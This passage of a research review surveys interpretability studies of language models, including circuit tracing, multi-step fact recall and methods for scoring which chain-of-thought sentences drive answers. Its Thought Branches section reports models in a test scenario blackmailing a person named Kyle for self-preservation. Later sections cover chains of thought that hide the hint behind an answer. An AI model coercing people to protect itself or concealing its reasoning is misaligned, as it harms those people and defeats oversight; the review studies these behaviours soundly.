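Lindsey and colleagues applied a similar test to rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the prediction for the last word. The same intervention at any other position had no effect, which is good evidence that the plan is located at the line break. The researchers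 found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

These examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can show what information moves from one word to another but not why the model attended to those words.

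### When the answer appears before the bridge

Biran and colleagues expected longer chains to work much the same way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* with questions that chain up to four facts. They used GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, and kept the questions for which a model correctly answered both the full question and each fact on its own. The table shows the average layer where Patchscopes first found the first bridge (at the last token of the subject) and the final answer (at the last token of the question).

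| Facts in the chain | Llama 3: first bridge | Llama 3: answer | GPT-J: first bridge | GPT-J: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

With two facts, the order matches what Biran and colleagues reported. With four facts, the answer in Llama 3 appears before the first bridge, which should be impossible if each step needs the result of the one before. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and say it becomes more common as chains get longer. The averages for GPT-J fit that claim less well. With three facts, its answer appears slightly before the second bridge (5.1 against 5.2), but with four it appears after the first three bridges. GPT-J answered only 42 of the four-fact questions correctly, so its averages may not be very stable.

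Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related entities in parallel, including the final answer, and that attention in later layers selects among them. They also corrupted activations at different layers and positions and concluded that early recall at the last token can influence which answer the model selects.

A less interesting explanation is that some of the answers were easy to guess. Liu and colleagues' selection criteria establish that the model knew each fact, but not that it needed all of them. If the wording alone makes an answer likely, that answer could appear very early. Running Biran and colleagues' filter on the longer questions would show how much of the inversion remains. Other evidence suggests that models can skip a step. Liu and colleagues cite a finding by Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, that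 models could still answer some multi-step questions after researchers removed the first fact.

Models also often fail to combine facts they know. Liu and colleagues' counts imply that when Llama 3 knew every fact a question required, it correctly answered 59% of the two-fact questions and 41% of the longer ones. For GPT-J, the figures are 44% for two facts, 27% for three and 19% for four.

A circuit map averaged over many questions can't show whether a model takes the steps in sequence. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for 100 two-fact questions in GPT-2 Large and combined the scores. MLPs dominated layers 0 to 10, another cluster of MLPs stood out around layers 17 to 22, and both attention heads and MLPs scored highly in layers 29 to 35. The paper attributes the early band to recalling a fact and suggests that the middle band may help to combine facts.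 But the scores don't identify any bridge, and a model that recalled both facts at once might produce a similar map. The three stages that Zhang, Hu and Wang described for IOI present much the same difficulty.

### Commonsense questions

Some circuits for commonsense knowledge reproduce the full model's performance much better than others, even when the question requires only one fact. Yao and colleagues used ACDC to find circuits in GPT-2 Medium for 14 kinds of knowledge. They then tested each circuit on new questions of the same kind, counting how often the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens. On questions about an object's category, the full model succeeded 64% of the time and the circuit 52%. On questions about the colour of the inside of a fruit, the full model succeeded 93% of the time and the circuit 13%.

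Averaged over all 14 kinds, the circuits did slightly better than the model on new questions (47% against 44%), but the gap was much larger for some kinds. On questions about the languages of countries, for example, the circuit succeeded on 75% and the full model on 16%. Yao and colleagues suggest that other components add noise that hides the knowledge. That may be true, but such a large difference from the model still counts against the circuit's faithfulness.

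*Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models, mainly Gemma 2 9B, answer questions that require choosing a fact and drawing a conclusion from it. One question is whether Harry Potter can book a flight on Asiana Airlines. The model's response is that he is a fictional character, that such characters can't book flights, and that the answer is no.

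Starting from the final "no", the researchers found the five attention heads with the largest direct effect on that token and noted which two earlier tokens those heads attended to most. They repeated this from each token they reached. Over 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, they describe a common pattern:

- At "Harry Potter", the model brings up several associated ideas, such as "wizard" and "fictional".
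- Just before it writes "fictional", attention heads retrieve these ideas and MLPs rank them.
- At the conclusion, the model combines what it has retrieved into "cannot" and then "no".

The associated ideas arise in parallel, while the three stages occur in sequence across both the text and the layers. Wang, Wan and colleagues found that the model often goes wrong at the middle stage, where it has the relevant fact available but selects another.

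They knocked out the identified components to confirm that these mattered, and improved the model's answers by fine-tuning selected heads and MLPs. The improvement supports the three stages only indirectly, because training many other parts of the model on such questions might also help. A more direct experiment would strengthen "wizard" over "fictional" inside the model and check whether it reaches the conclusion that fits a wizard.

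### Logic in larger models

Earlier circuit studies of arithmetic, syllogisms and propositional logic mostly covered problems that the model answers immediately. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studies longer deductions in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each problem lists facts and rules, represented by letters, and the model writes one inference per line. For example, it might select fact A, apply rule 4 and derive D.

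Most tokens in these lines are predictable. The model's predictions are uncertain mainly where it has to choose a fact, decide whether to add another, or choose a rule. Nguyen and colleagues focused on those choices. They made pairs of prompts that differed in one relevant detail, such as a fact or the condition of a rule, so that the correct choice also differed. They patched one head at a time from the original prompt into the altered one and measured how much this raised the probability of the original choice.

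Patching at the altered fact or rule identified heads that seem to read it, and patching at the token just before the choice identified heads that seem to make the choice. The reading heads were concentrated in earlier layers than the deciding heads, so the two steps appear to happen in order within one forward pass. However, names such as "Read Fact" reflect only where the researchers patched.

In another set of prompts, the worked examples differed in whether they explored the possible inferences level by level or followed one line of inference as far as it would go. The same patching method located heads that seem to detect this search strategy. Nguyen and colleagues attribute coordination of the overall strategy mainly to the higher layers.

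The specialised heads make up about 3% of all heads. Knocking them out reduced performance greatly on two sets of logic problems but only slightly on a test of general knowledge. Li and Subramani did not find this kind of specificity in most of their circuits. Nguyen and colleagues may have found it partly because they left the MLPs out of their circuits, since whole MLPs tend to matter for every task. Their circuits therefore show how information moves between facts, rules and choices, but not what the MLPs do with it.

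The models were also unreliable at this task. On the synthetic problems, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the individual inferences right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%. Averaging a patch's effect over many prompts shows which heads push towards the right choice, but not why the models so often choose wrongly despite them.

The model writes out the intermediate results in these problems. Once the model has written D, every later token can attend to D, so the model doesn't have to hold it in its layers from one inference to the next. A researcher can then replace D by editing the text.

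## Can token scores show which parts of a written chain of thought matter?

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before answering. Each token becomes input to all later passes through the layers, so researchers can test its effect without finding where the network stores information. They can delete a word, replace it, or have the model write a different sentence, and see how the answer changes.

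The simplest such test, leave-one-out scoring, removes one unit of text (a token, word or sentence) and keeps the rest. For a question *Q*, reasoning *R* and answer *A*, the score of unit *i* is

$$s_i = \log P(A \mid Q, R) - \log P(A \mid Q, R_{\setminus i})$$

Suppose a model is asked how many pens remain after someone takes 2 pens from 3 boxes of 4 pens each. It writes "Let me see. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pens" and then gives the answer "10" a probability of 0.90. If the probability falls to 0.45 without the calculation, the calculation scores log(0.90 / 0.45) = 0.69. If it falls only to 0.88 without "Let me see", those words score 0.02.

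If the model also writes "So we start with 12", deleting either mention of 12 leaves the other. The probability then falls only to 0.88, and each sentence scores 0.02, the same as "Let me see". Deleting both would still lower the probability to 0.45. Similarly, the three name movers in GPT-2 looked dispensable because other heads made up for their loss.

Later text can also make an earlier step look unimportant. If the chain goes on to "12 − 2 = 10", the model can copy the 10, so deleting the multiplication has little effect on the answer. Yet the model might never have reached the subtraction without it. Letting the model rewrite everything after the deletion avoids this problem, but the model may then write the missing step again.

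### Deleting tokens until few are left

*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (Singh and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) deals with redundancy by making deletions cumulative. Its procedure, greedy pruning, tries deleting each token individually, removes the one whose deletion lowers the likelihood least, and then rescores the remaining tokens. In the pens example, it would delete one mention of 12 early. The other mention would then score log(0.88 / 0.45) = 0.67 and stay.

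For Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, token scores from the full chain predicted later deletions less well than scores recalculated during pruning. A token's importance therefore depends on which other tokens remain.

Singh and Hakkani-Tür checked that the shortened chains kept useful content by training weaker models on them. At equal length, greedily pruned chains made better training data than chains shortened by four other methods, including one that used importance labels from GPT-4. In 1,000 GSM8K chains, greedy pruning removed pronouns and other referring expressions early and kept equations and mathematical symbols longest.

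The objective may account for part of that pattern. The main version of greedy pruning preserves the joint probability of the answer and the remaining reasoning. As the formula is written, each remaining token contributes its own log probability, so deleting a hard-to-predict token removes a large negative term. A token with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, compared with −0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99. Much of an equation is predictable once the numbers are known, so this objective would favor keeping equations whether or not the answer depended on them. When pruning preserved only the answer's probability, equations were still removed last, but the differences between categories shrank. The weaker models also learned less from chains pruned this way.

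Singh and Hakkani-Tür ask in their title whether models "encode" importance. A small network given only the attention paid to each token predicted the deletion scores on new problems with a correlation of 0.88. As with other probes, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. Singh and Hakkani-Tür say that the pruning ranks are not meant as causal explanations of the model's internal computation.

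### Rewriting the chain from a chosen sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) scored each sentence in a chain of thought by having the model rewrite the text after it. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which was trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten hard maths problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

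1. Cut the chain just before the sentence and have the model continue to an answer 100 times.
2. Keep only the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original one.
3. Have the model continue 100 times from just after the original sentence.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits with four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a correct final answer declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. An older test, which interrupts the chain at each sentence and forces an answer, doesn't detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet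 done the conversion at that point.

The two tests also disagree in general. Forcing an answer gives the highest scores to calculations, whereas resampling gives them to plans and expressions of doubt, such as sentences that begin with "Wait". Both results can be right, because a calculation may supply the answer even though an earlier plan made that calculation almost inevitable.

Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with two attention-based measures. The first was how much attention a sentence receives from heads that focus on a few earlier sentences. Its rank correlation with the sentence's effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling, averaged 0.22. The second measure blocked all attention to a sentence and recorded how much later sentences changed. Its correlation with resampling averaged 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider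 these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that blocking attention should leave out. However, the correlations are too low for one measure to replace another when ranking the sentences of a particular chain.

### When the deleted step comes back

Resampling can underestimate a sentence's effect if the model restates the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the chain. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes. They then measured the sentence's effect using only continuations in which nothing similar reappeared.

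The main test was a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone called Kyle to protect itself. With ordinary resampling, all types of sentence looked about equally important in the four models. With the stricter measure, plans had the largest effects. Statements about self-preservation had almost no effect, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, and disappeared after one to four resampling attempts.

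The measure partly guarantees the result for plans, because a chain with no sentence resembling a plan to threaten Kyle is very unlikely to end in a threat to Kyle. The result for self-preservation is more informative and suggests that writing "My survival takes precedence" did little to cause the blackmail. It doesn't rule out that something in the model's activations helped cause the blackmail without being written down.

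Macar and colleagues also found that handwritten edits are a poor test of a step's importance. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns at influential points in the chain. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other chains barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point reduced it much more, in some cases to zero. The model often ignored or quickly overrode text that did not fit its reasoning. A handwritten replacement that has no effect is therefore only weak evidence that the original step was unimportant.

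### Do models recognise the words that change their output?

A different problem with leave-one-out scores for single words is that the words with large effects often seem irrelevant. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted words from chains of thought written by four models (Qwen-3.5-4B and 9B, and Gemma-3-12B and 27B). They call a word a pivot if deleting it changes the model's top prediction at a later point, and the word actually written there is the top prediction either before or after the deletion.

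In one chain of thought, Qwen-3.5-4B had written "completely safe and harmless. While they are not a", and its most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting the "and" 17 words earlier lowered "complete" to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely next word, at 12.1%. When the researchers showed the model the text with "and" marked and asked whether deleting it would change the next word, the model answered no.

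On 100 questions from each of three datasets, the Qwen models wrongly answered no for 31–80% of pivots, depending on the model and dataset, and the Gemma models for 11–46%. Larger models were not consistently better. Jiang and colleagues also scored each prompt word by its effect on the probability of the whole response. The models labeled 9–68% of the words with a substantial effect as irrelevant.

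Many of the pivots behind these rates may be near-ties, as in the example, where a small disturbance can change the order of two words. The rates cover only words that have an effect, so a model that answered no to every question would score 100%. At the level of the whole response, the researchers told the model that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler, which encourages the answer they were counting.

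There is also little evidence that the models use information specific to themselves when they answer. GPT-5.6 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which did not write the chains, gave similar answers about the same words. The answers seem to depend on whether a word looks relevant to the problem, so they are reasonable guesses about the word's effect rather than reports of it.

That judgment proved useful. Jiang and colleagues took the prompt word with the largest effect among those the model judged irrelevant, set its keys and values to zero, and had the model answer again. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

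| Word suppressed | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| Largest effect, whatever the judgment | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| Largest effect among words judged relevant | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| Largest effect among words judged irrelevant | 81.2% | 87.8% |

Across five datasets, the average gain was 3.9 points for the smallest model and 1.1 to 1.5 points for the others. The second row shows the limit of using the leave-one-out score alone. It ranks a number that the calculation needs alongside a stray word that misleads the model, because removing either one changes the output. Jiang and colleagues use the absolute size of the change, so their score doesn't show whether the word made the response more or less likely.

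### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

A chain of thought could guide a model to its answer or justify one that the model would have given anyway. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' answers before and after they wrote a chain. It used five sets of multiple-choice questions that mostly required commonsense or analytical reasoning, where earlier work had found that writing out the steps helps little.

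Models distilled from a stronger reasoning model, like the one in *Thought Anchors*, changed their answer in 65% of cases. Ordinary instruction-tuned models did so in 25%, and models trained to reason by reinforcement learning in 24%. When the reinforcement-learning models changed an answer, they were more likely than the instruction-tuned models to correct a mistake.

A model may consider alternatives in its chain of thought and then return to its first choice, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the chain only justified that choice. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of the final answer after each step. This probability usually stayed flat in the instruction-tuned models and rose in the distilled ones, often sharply at the last step. They interpret the late rise as a sign that the whole chain was necessary, but a simpler explanation is that the last step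 often states the answer. Like the forced-answer test, their measurement can miss a plan whose effect comes later.

They then added a misleading hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X", and examined cases where the model switched to X. A common test of faithfulness counts a chain as unfaithful if it does not acknowledge the hint. In two of the distilled models, chains that left out the hint still often raised the probability of X step by step, which suggests that the hint had not already settled the answer. In the reasoning models, the probability of X was high from the start even when the chain did acknowledge the hint. Whether a chain names the causes of the answer therefore does not show whether the chain influences it.

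Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test may label a chain unfaithful for omitting the hint when the chain is only incomplete, since any short text must leave out most of what happens in a network. In three small models, the test labelled at least 80% of chains unfaithful. Yet replacing those chains with "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one setting.

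They also sampled many chains per question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this reached almost 90% with 16 chains. Most single chains could still omit the hint. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time. For hints hidden in metadata or in the formatting of examples, extra samples made little difference in the small models.

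The strongest part of their case is a mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect from its effect through the written text. They take the chain *c<sub>h</sub>* that the model wrote with the hint, put it after the question *x* without the hint, and compare it with the ordinary chain *c*:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,\big]$$

Here *p<sub>h</sub>* is the probability of the hinted answer. If it were 0.2 with the ordinary chain and 0.5 with the transplanted one, the text alone would account for a rise of 0.3. With the professor hint, the effect was reliably different from zero in all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains did not mention the hint. But in Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, chains written under a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

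Macar and colleagues did a similar transplant on 40 questions, moving a growing part of each chain to a prompt without the hint and resampling the rest. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seemed to bias many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, chains written with the hint contained the word "Wait" 30% less often.

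Both experiments count against the view that such chains are only written to justify an answer the model has already settled on. But Zaman and Srivastava go further and call a chain faithful because the answer depends on it. Someone checking why a model chose option B would want to know about the professor. A chain that reaches B through a biased selection of facts contributes to the answer but leaves out the reason for the selection. Replacing the chain with dots tests only whether it contributes. On the evidence so far, written reasoning often affects the answer, but a reader can't rely on it to include everything else that did.

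### How these scores differ from self-influence

Self-influence estimates how much the model's fit to a piece of text depends on training on that text, whereas the tests above change the text and keep the weights fixed. Gradient attribution also keeps the weights fixed, but like self-influence, it estimates the effect of a change without making it. It applies to text the same kind of estimate that edge attribution patching uses.

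| Score | What it asks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | How much does the answer's probability fall without this token? | One run per token |
| Greedy pruning | Which tokens can go together with the least harm? | About 94,000 runs to halve a chain of 500 tokens |
| Resampling | How would the answers differ if the model had written something else here? | Up to about 30 million generated tokens for an average chain in *Thought Anchors* |
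| Gradient attribution | How would the answer respond to a small change in this token's vector? | One forward and one backward pass for all tokens |
| Self-influence | How much could training on this token improve the model's prediction of it? | A gradient and an inverse-Hessian product per token |

The figures assume that greedy pruning uses no shortcuts and that resampling generates 100 continuations per sentence, each as long as the text it replaces.

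A token's self-influence should often differ from its importance to the final answer. In "3 × 4 = 12", a competent model predicts "12" with near certainty, so the gradient of that token's own loss is close to zero, and so is its self-influence. Deleting the token may still make the final answer wrong. A name at the start of a word problem has high self-influence because the model can't predict it, even though the answer doesn't depend on it.

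None of the studies of written reasoning described here compares its scores with self-influence, but *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares intervention scores with other attribution methods. It removes one unit at a time and fits linear equations for how each unit's log probability depends on the earlier ones. On five datasets and four reasoning models, these scores matched the models' behaviour better than the alternatives did. Adding self-influence to such a comparison would be fairly simple for short chains and would show whether self-influence helps identify which tokens a model uses.

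### Circuits that span many generated tokens

A circuit normally describes one pass through the layers, which produces one token, while a chain of thought may take thousands of passes. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes two ways of extending patching to longer outputs. Next-token patching measures the effect on each new token separately, given the correct preceding text. If a patch made the model write 15 instead of 12, the method would restore the 12 before measuring the next token. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole sequences.

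*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate attribution graph for each written step, using the kind of stand-in features that Lindsey and colleagues used for the question about Dallas. *GraphGhost* (2025) links such graphs together. It traces the answer back to the tokens that contributed to it, then does the same for each of those tokens that the model generated, and repeats this until it reaches the question. In an example with Qwen3-0.6B, this connects the answer 14 to the earlier numbers that contributed to it.

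In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) say that a single circuit for a whole chain would take too much computation and be too detailed to be useful. They instead trace a small circuit for each sentence, starting from a few of its tokens. They prefer tokens where the model was uncertain and where a replacement changes the rest of the sentence and the model's next predictions. A neural network compresses each circuit into a vector, and the method compares the sequence of vectors with one made from the model's hidden states for the same sentences. It treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. On four datasets of labelled chains, the method detected unfaithful chains better than earlier methods did.

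The result is a detector rather than a circuit for the whole chain, because Shen and colleagues connect sentences by their order and the similarity of their vectors without tracing how one sentence's circuit affects the next. The method also compares two quantities derived from the model's activations, so a mismatch doesn't directly show that the written reasoning differs from the model's computation.

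Bogdan and colleagues have better evidence for the links between sentences. In the problem about binary digits, they blocked attention to one sentence at a time and found a chain of dependencies. It runs from rechecking the answer of 20 (sentence 12) to finding that it conflicts with 19 (sentence 43), returning to the conflict (sentence 65) and explaining the mistake (sentence 66). They call this a "tentative CoT circuit". But they blocked attention in every head and layer at once, so the links don't show which components carry the information. Blocking only a few heads between sentences 12 and 43, and checking whether the model still writes that the answers conflict, would begin to connect the written steps to a circuit.
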